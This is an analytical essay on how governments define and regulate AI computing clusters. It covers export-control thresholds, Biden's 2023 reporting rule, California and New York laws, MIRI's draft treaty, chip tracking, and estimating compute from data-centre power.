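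The United States replaced CTP in 2006 with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which multiplies each processor's rate by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type built for scientific computing, and 0.3 for all others, so machines made of mass-market processors can be faster before they reach the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, part of the Commerce Department's export regulations, still includes APP. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it leaves out nearly all the computation an AI accelerator does when it trains a model.

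These controls failed because buyers could assemble the capability from parts that were each too small to be covered. A rule about clusters applies to the assembled machine, so its owner gains nothing by splitting up the purchase. But someone has to report the machine, and an exporter often can't know what a foreign customer will connect after delivery. A government can require owners in its own territory to report their clusters. It has much less power over owners abroad, which is one reason to control the chips as well.

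### The export-control supercomputer

In October 2022 the United States added a definition of "supercomputer" to its export rules that covers a roomful of equipment. It applies to a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or at least 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. (The rule uses "petaflop" to mean 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.) The Bureau of Industry and Security had kept this wording in force as of August 2026.

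The definition requires the machines to work together because it uses the word "system", which the same regulations define as a combination of parts that "operate together to perform a function". The definition doesn't mention network speed. A note adds that a typical supercomputer has thousands of closely coupled computing cores and needs cooling.

The choice of 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic fits the rule's main concern, which is weapons design. The rule requires a licence for certain items intended for a supercomputer in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified it largely by China's use of such machines to design nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. The agency had already restricted four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. Its 2022 justification also mentioned military AI and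 surveillance, but the rule set no threshold for the shorter number formats those uses rely on.

Nvidia's data sheet rates the H100 at 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 64-bit arithmetic with its matrix units and 34 × 10¹² without them. Reaching 100 petaflops therefore takes about 1,500 chips with the matrix units and about 2,900 without them. The 32-bit rate is also 67 × 10¹², so reaching 200 petaflops at 32 bits takes about 3,000 chips. A cluster of 3,000 chips was already small for AI in 2023, when each of Meta's two new clusters had eight times as many.

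The volume limit works as a co-location condition, but it depends on density. According to a note in the regulations, 41,600 cubic feet corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high, each on a base 4 feet square, which is room for 400 racks. Meta put 16 H100s in a rack, so 3,000 chips would fill about 187 racks and leave more than half the volume for aisles, which the note allows the owner to include. An owner who spread the same chips out to no more than three per rack space would stay below the threshold. The extra floor space would cost much less than the chips.

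The text is also unclear about machines larger than the volume. Meta's clusters of 1,536 racks would each need nearly four times that volume. If the whole system has to fit inside, the world's biggest supercomputers fall outside the definition. It makes more sense to apply the test to any part of a system that fits, in which case each of Meta's clusters easily qualifies.

### The 2023 executive order

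President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first American measure to require reports on AI clusters inside the United States. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The order required the Commerce Department to write a technical definition and provided a temporary one, under which a cluster had to meet three conditions.

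The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The order did not define "datacenter", so the term could mean a building or a campus.

They also had to be "transitively connected" by data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Two machines are transitively connected if they are linked directly or through a chain of other machines. If server A has a fast link to server B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even if no cable runs from A to C. If the order had required direct links between all machines, hardly any large cluster would have qualified, because engineers never wire every server to every other. The order didn't specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applied to one cable, to all of a server's cables combined or to the path between two distant servers. An eight-GPU H100 server typically has eight network links of 400 Gbit/s each,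 so the newest clusters met the threshold on either of the first two readings. It is less clear whether a bandwidth threshold can determine where a cluster ends, and this matters more when training spans several sites.

Finally, the cluster needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". The order didn't specify the numerical precision, which affects how many chips are needed to reach the threshold. An H100 performs 989 × 10¹² operations per second at 16 bits, so the threshold corresponds to about 101,000 chips. At 8 bits it performs twice as many, so about 51,000 chips are enough.

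The order also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for clusters would perform that many operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about 34 days at 34 per cent utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at that utilisation, but Nvidia's 16-bit rate implies only about 38,000. A cluster of 38,000 has less than two-fifths of the reportable capacity, so its owner could train a reportable model in three months without having to report the cluster, although the developer would still have to report the model.

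Heim and colleagues accepted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. They still thought the reports would be useful for showing the government which companies it needed to deal with.

### Commerce's proposal of September 2024

The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The Federal Register text would require a company to notify the department every quarter if it had acquired a qualifying cluster or planned to do so within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer questions. After reporting, it would have to confirm each quarter that nothing had changed, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

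The proposal raised the definition's network threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. If the figure applies to a single link, it separates H100 clusters, which use 400 Gbit/s links, from the previous generation, in which 200 Gbit/s links were common. The proposal also required a capacity greater than 10²⁰ operations per second "without sparsity", which ruled out the doubled figures in Nvidia's marketing. Under an explanatory note, one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. Chip makers count the same way, so a company could use data-sheet figures directly.

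The proposal also dropped the words about a single datacenter. The change is easy to miss because Commerce lists the new conditions without comparing them with the old ones, and says elsewhere in the notice that it has included the technical conditions in Biden's order. For some machines, this change matters more than the change in bandwidth. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s has a capacity of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, but it fills five buildings. If each building is a data centre, as Meta counts them, the average one holds about 25,800 chips, with a capacity of 2.6 × 10¹⁹ at 16 bits and 5.1 × 10¹⁹ at 8 bits. Meta would then have had nothing to report under Biden's order, but one reportable cluster under Commerce's text.

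The proposed duty covered anyone located in the United States and any firm organised under American law, including its foreign branches. Because the definition did not require the machines to share a building, it could in principle apply to a cluster that crossed a border.

Commerce asked for comments on the thresholds by 11 October 2024 but had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Days later a new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. The United States has had no general reporting requirement for AI clusters since then.

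### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It kept Biden's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second and required that the cluster be usable for training AI. It too had no co-location condition. Versions without one had been in the legislature since February, months before the Commerce proposal.

Biden's order required owners to tell the government about their clusters, whereas SB 1047 would have required operators to check their customers. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and means of payment and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's work down. The bill covered models that took more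 than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were. The definition of a cluster played little part in the dispute. SB 53, the AI safety law California passed a year later, places duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

### The "covered chip cluster"

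The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, proposes a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

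Countries that joined would have to move every "covered chip cluster" into a monitored facility. Article II of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two of the institute's researchers, sets the threshold at more than 16 H100-equivalents. Two servers with eight H100s each are therefore exempt, but adding a third would bring all three under the treaty. The version by Scher and colleagues also sets a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

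A capacity of 16 H100s is less than a six-thousandth of Biden's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. The threshold is low because the prohibited training run is small. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at their full 16-bit rate, or about five years at 40 per cent utilisation. At 40 per cent, they could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in under three weeks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), 16 H100-equivalents cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. The agreement would therefore affect universities, whereas the Commerce Department expected its rule to affect only well-resourced technology companies.

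The biggest difference in wording is that Biden's order required shared premises, a fast network and high capacity together, while the draft treaty requires only one of its three conditions. Under the treaty, chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between servers, or are networked to perform work together. Three H100 servers in one building qualify even if no cable connects them and three different companies own them. This is not a cluster in the engineering sense, but it is included for a reason. Connecting three servers takes little time, so a country that wanted to cheat could leave them unconnected until the inspectors had gone.

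As drafted, the sentence even covers all the H100s in the world taken together, because it applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold. It is presumably meant to cover only chips that belong together in some way, since otherwise the three tests would be pointless.

A threshold this low could also be reached with consumer equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of them would match 16 H100s. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to be confident that nobody was secretly assembling that many gaming cards. The same study does not give an exact size for a "large" cluster, because no particular number is known to be significant and a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time.

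That objection applies to all five definitions. It doesn't make thresholds useless, since speed limits and tax brackets are also somewhat arbitrary, but a cluster just below the line is nearly as capable as one just above it. A government can allow for this by setting the line well below the size that worries it, as MIRI does and Biden's order did not.

### Why the precision matters

The order, the Commerce proposal and SB 1047 all use 10²⁰ operations per second, but none specifies a numerical precision. The following approximate chip counts for each threshold are based on Nvidia's data sheets, without sparsity.

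| Threshold | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits | 1,500 | 2,500 | over 70,000 |
| 200 petaflops at 32 bits | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10²⁰ per second at 16 bits | 101,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁰ per second at 8 bits | 51,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10²⁰ per second at 4 bits | no 4-bit mode | 10,000 | 6,700 |

A cluster of 60,000 H100s in one building performs 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits, so whether the company that owned it had to report it under Biden's order depended on which precision was counted. Counting 8-bit operations with sparsity would have put even 30,000 chips over the threshold. Commerce's wording ruled out counting sparsity but did not specify which precision to use.

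The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using a chip's fastest format, while "for training AI" suggests using only formats in which developers train. In 2023 that mostly meant 16 bits and now it probably means 8, so on the second reading the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold has roughly halved, even though nobody amended the text. The number of Blackwell chips needed would also halve if 4-bit training became normal.

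Chips are also getting faster at any given precision, and the two effects multiply. At 16 bits, meeting the threshold takes 101,000 H100s, whose servers need about 129 megawatts. At 8 bits, 20,000 Blackwell chips would meet it with about 39 megawatts, going by the power draw of Meta's installations. A rule written for a handful of giant machines would by now apply to many medium-sized ones. Some regulators might welcome that, since developers also learn to train better models with the same amount of computing. But the rule's scope would have widened because of a chip maker's choice of number format, when it should depend on a decision about risk.

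Stating the precision solves only part of the problem. The 2022 definition states it, but Nvidia later removed most of the 64-bit hardware from its Blackwell Ultra chips, largely to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic. A cluster would need over 70,000 of these chips to reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. The definition still works for them only because it includes an alternative 32-bit threshold.

The draft treaty deals with this by multiplying the rate by the length of the numbers. Its measure, Total Processing Performance, comes from export controls on chips:

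TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number).

The factor of 2 in the TPP formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 scores about 15,840 at either its 16-bit rate (990 × 16) or its 8-bit rate (1,979 × 8), since halving the length doubles the speed. Blackwell Ultra's score does depend on the rate used. Its 4-bit mode is six times as fast as its 16-bit mode, so it scores 40,000 at 16 bits and 60,000 at 4. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16 bits *or* a TPP of 15,840. One Blackwell Ultra chip is therefore 2.5 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 3.8 by the second, using its 4-bit score. A clause requiring owners to use the highest score would remove the ambiguity.

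### The operator as the party that reports

The operator of a cluster is in the best position to apply these definitions to a real machine, because it installed the network, assigns the machines to jobs and bills for them. The landlord knows how much power a tenant draws but may not know what is in the racks. The chip maker knows what it sold, but not whether the buyer resold the chips or how it connected them. The developer that trains the model knows the most about the job, but it is also the party the government is trying to check.

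Cloud providers already record most of the necessary information. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024 and examined providers' privacy policies. For billing, providers record which hardware a customer reserved and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify. To keep the cluster working properly, they monitor its power consumption and the traffic between servers. Some also record how busy each chip is. Providers also know the layout of the network, so they know which machines can work on the same job. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

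An operator can use these records to estimate how much computing a customer used. The simple method multiplies the peak rate of the reserved chips by the number of hours and an assumed utilisation. The customer may have divided the machines among several jobs, so the result is only an upper limit for any one job. A more exact method uses measurements from the chips, such as counts of the instructions they executed. Traffic between servers helps show which servers were working together.

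An operator may even be able to tell training from other work. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the outside world. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They caution that the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, while commercial customers are more varied and may disguise their work. They add that an error rate of 5 per cent could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

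Concentrating on the largest clusters limits the burden on everyone else. A separate 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however small. An advisory committee on telecommunications security criticised it as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers. Heim and colleagues confine their scheme to customers with enough computing power to train or run the most advanced models. These customers are few, and nearly all are companies.

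The legal texts define this party differently. Biden's order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, while SB 1047 applied to whoever operated one. At Colossus 1, SpaceX owns the chips and Anthropic has contracted to use all of them. SpaceX possesses the cluster, but one could argue that Anthropic acquired it by leasing all of its capacity. A duty on both would produce two reports of one machine, and officials would have to catch the duplicate when adding up the national total. A duty on the owner alone would avoid the double count but leave out the firm that decides what to train, unless the owner also had to name its customers.

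Customers can also split their work among operators. A developer might start training a model with one cloud company and finish with another, so that neither sees a total above the limit. In banking, breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report is called structuring. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators record the rate of computing available to each customer as well as the total used. A customer with 100,000 chips for one week has used little so far, but the size of the cluster is already a warning sign. Providers would probably also have to share some information with each other.

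An operator's reports are least reliable when it is also the developer. Google and Meta train models on their own clusters, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have had large financial stakes in the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both operator and developer profit from fast progress. Their remedies include spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for operators. They also recommend a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would let an inspector compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number in its reported clusters.

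## The case for counting accelerators or training computation

The chip registry that Heim and colleagues recommend as a check on cluster reports could itself be the basis of regulation. An owner can join two clusters with new cables and switches, or split one, without buying or selling any chips. Accelerators are also easier to count than clusters because each is a separate object. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so officials can count them at the point of sale. An alternative is to place duties on the training run or on the company responsible for it, regardless of the hardware used. Neither approach depends on how many buildings house the machines.

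### The AI Diffusion rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security made the most ambitious attempt to ration accelerators in the last week of Biden's presidency. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers the Bureau considered low-risk. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

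The rule measured chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), the score that MIRI's draft treaty also uses. It covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of an H100's score. It also covered any chip scoring at least 1,600 with a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have split a powerful design into several small chips, each scoring below 4,800, for the buyer to reconnect.

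TPP scores can be added together, so the bureau could use the same unit to set limits for companies and countries. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The existing restrictions on China, other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau stayed in place. The new limits applied to the rest of the world. Converted at 15,840 TPP per H100, the main ones were:

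| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company's chips in one country, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company's chips in one country, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| One approved company's chips in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

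The bureau estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require in each period, and set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind those estimates. Each limit covered all of a company's chips in a country, whether or not they were in the same cluster. The bureau was worried about clusters, but it regulated chips because it has power over exports.

The country limit was also looser than it looked. Approved companies' chips did not count towards it, and several such companies could operate in the same country. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get twice the allocation.

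### Approving companies and their sites

Approved companies were called validated end users. The bureau had opened this status to data centres in October 2024 so that buyers it had vetted could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion rule split the status into "national" and "universal" types. National validated end users were subject to the per-country limits in the table. Universal ones, which had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, could build in most of the world under a single authorisation.

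Universal users could place no more than 25 per cent of their total computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in India, more than India's whole allocation for ordinary licences.

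The bureau approved sites as well as buyers. The chips' owner had to apply, and if another company operated them, that company needed approval too. A universal user had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. The bureau planned to publish each approved company's name and authorised addresses, but a company could have its corporate address published instead of the site's, so the public list would not always have shown where the chips were.

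This part of the rule was needed because a limit on chips does not protect them once they arrive. Their security depends on the site, so a system built on counting accelerators still needed a register of data centres.

### What replaced the rule

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two parts survive: an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology.

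The new rule restores the earlier licence requirements, which covered China and other countries. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies based in the United States are exempt in those five countries, but exporters must report the sales.

Licence requirements depend on a company's nationality as well as the chips' destination. The bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a company whose ultimate parent is based in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever that company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever had a gap on this point.

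Until November, however, a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop customers from using such rentals to get round the limits on shipments.

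An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if their TPP is calculated from 16-bit performance. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and work as a unified whole. A later change of use may also require a licence, for example if an owner bought chips to serve European customers and then switches to Chinese customers, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

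The rule measures chips, adds them up by data centre and applies the result according to where the customer is based. A record of sales would cover only the chips, so officials also need the operator's customer records.

Congress may soon write some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days. The bill takes language from three earlier proposals, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying the bill would ban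 sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. If the bill passes, a later administration could not drop the remote-access requirement on its own, as the current one dropped the Diffusion rule.

### Tracking chips after the sale

A count at the point of sale becomes less accurate whenever someone resells or smuggles a chip. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that smuggling is already happening on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

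The Chip Security Act is meant to keep the count accurate. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. The options include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Several servers can therefore narrow down the location, provided nobody has copied the key.

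The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later actions partly support his account. In late November it said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

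The inspections may be weaker than they appear. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound. The committee's text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

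### What a chip total leaves out

Even a perfect count would not show whether the chips can train one model together. Suppose a country has 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation. In a single cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. If they were divided equally among 50 universities, the country's TPP and the total computation over those 58 days would be the same, but the computation would be spread over 50 separate models, and any one university would need eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP alone.

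The United States' export rule of October 2022 tried to account for how well chips work together. It covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it in China. The government dropped the bandwidth test a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, so the slower links had not prevented the chips from being used together to train a model.

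The case for counting chips anyway is that owners can rearrange them. The 50 universities could sell their chips to one buyer, who could assemble the large cluster within months. A limit on chips constrains any cluster that someone might build from them before it is built. But it also restricts owners who never intend to build a large cluster, such as a hospital network or a company that only runs finished models. The Diffusion rule's yearly exemption of 1,700 H100s for each company would have spared many of them.

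### Thresholds for training runs

Laws on training runs count the computation a developer has used. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

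California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish certain information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

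New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models trained on the outputs of such a model if the training cost more than $5 million, since a developer can copy much of a large model's ability this way with far less computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments, including the $500 million revenue test, that brought it close to California's law.

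These thresholds have an advantage over the cluster thresholds because faster chips and shorter number formats do not by themselves make more models subject to a FLOP threshold, although they make it cheaper to reach.

### A small cluster and a large one

A FLOP threshold treats a long run on a small cluster the same as a short run on a large one. The following figures assume H100s at their 16-bit rate and 40 per cent utilisation.

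| | Small cluster | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Peak rate | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Power capacity of the servers | 1.5 megawatts | 153 megawatts |
| Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | 244 days | 2.4 days |
| Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.7 years | 24 days |

The small cluster performs 1,200 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 21.1 million seconds = 10²⁵ FLOP. The large cluster has 100 times as many chips, so it needs a hundredth of the time. Real clusters would differ somewhat, since large ones usually lose more time to failures and communication.

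Both developers would reach the EU threshold, and their models could be identical. Biden's 2023 order would have required the owner of the large cluster to report it, even if the cluster was never used for training. The small cluster would have been exempt because it has about one-eightieth of the capacity that triggered reporting.

Officials would have eight months to find out about the first run, but the second could start and finish within the two weeks that the EU allows for notification. A government that wants to ask questions before such a run starts therefore needs to know about the cluster already.

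At higher computation totals, the two kinds of threshold apply to largely the same companies. Few developers would spend 6.7 years training one model, because competitors would overtake it long before it was finished. A developer needs about 16,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within six months. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore applies in practice to companies with access to large clusters. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can also apply to a company whose cluster is too small for anyone to have reported.

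### Regulating the developer

A total can still be a poor guide to what a model can do. For a standard language model, training computation is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 consists of two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time.

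Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would regulate companies based on a measure such as spending on AI research and development. They argue that developers increasingly improve models in ways that the size of a training run does not capture, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Many sensible duties, such as protecting whistleblowers and preventing the theft of models, also apply to the whole company rather than to individual models.

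Regulating the company also solves a problem with cluster reports, because a duty on the developer would still apply if Anthropic moved from SpaceX's Colossus 1 to other clusters.

A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid California's heaviest duties, which depend on revenue. A test based on spending would cover it. Neither test helps against a developer that hides its work, and inspectors cannot use a company's accounts to find its machines.

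### Checking the developer's figure

Often only the developer knows the FLOP total, because the formula requires the number of parameters and tokens, which most leading companies now keep secret. Heim and colleagues warn that developers' reports may become less reliable as the incentives to conceal results grow. They want compute providers to check these reports, much as governments require airlines to verify passengers' identities and banks to watch for illicit payments.

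Hardware records make such a check possible because they provide a second way to calculate the same number. Meta reports that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta used up to about 16,000 H100s, which would take around 70 days to perform that much computation at 40 per cent utilisation. If a developer with the same hardware records reported only 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported computation would account for 18 of those days, and a regulator could ask what the chips were used for during the other 52.

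The developer might have a good explanation, such as failed experiments or work on another model. Errors in the other direction are harder to spot, because the EU's total includes computing used to generate synthetic training data. A developer may have generated that data months earlier with another provider, in which case no single operator's records would show the full total.

Hardware records also cannot show whether a developer has met its other obligations. Heim and colleagues conclude that, without seeing a customer's code and data, providers cannot currently verify what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. They think further research could let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

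## How well power capacity indicates AI computing capacity

The records that can expose a false FLOP total come from inside the data centre, but a planning office or energy regulator usually sees only the grid connection, permits, buildings and cooling equipment. A government can base AI policy on facilities alone only if these reveal enough about the computing inside. Pilz and Heim call power capacity one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity, because owners rarely publish the performance of their hardware, but they warn that it gives only a coarse estimate.

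### From megawatts to FLOP/s

The estimate starts with the power of the whole facility and works inwards to the chips:

FLOP/s = (facility power × share used for AI) ÷ (overheads × power per chip) × FLOP/s per chip.

Epoch AI has published typical power overheads, based largely on Nvidia's GB200 racks running at full load. A server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs because it also contains ordinary processors and networking parts. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply the total by 1.14, which gives IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, which gives facility power. The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the GPUs use about 41 per cent of the site's peak power.

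Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, differs between owners. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about a site. Using the wrong value changes the estimated number of chips by about a sixth. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, points out that the ratio can also mislead. A liquid-cooled site can have a worse ratio than an air-cooled one while using less electricity, because fans inside the servers count as IT power and liquid-cooled servers need less fan power.

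Pilz and Heim use a simpler calculation, dividing 20 megawatts by the 10.2 kilowatts of an eight-GPU server to get about 16,000 H100s (20,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8 = 15,686). They call this a simplified estimate, since it leaves no power for anything except the servers. If the 20 megawatts must also run the cooling and the other IT equipment, applying Epoch AI's factors of 1.4 and 1.14 reduces the number to about 9,800.

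The same steps for a 100-megawatt site devoted to AI give 71 megawatts of IT power and 63 megawatts for the servers. That is enough for 49,000 H100s, which together perform 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

Colossus 1, a real machine, gives a higher figure. The 200,000 chips that Pilz and colleagues rated at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts. At that ratio, 100 megawatts would power about 67,000 chips and provide about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, over a third more than the first calculation gave. Most of the gap probably arises because the 300 megawatts is closer to the machine's IT power than to the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI puts the IT power that month at 278 megawatts, and multiplying by the factor of 1.4 gives about 390 megawatts for the site. A regulator who confused the two measures would be wrong by up to 40 per cent, in addition to any error from not knowing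 which chips the site contained.

### The same power with newer chips

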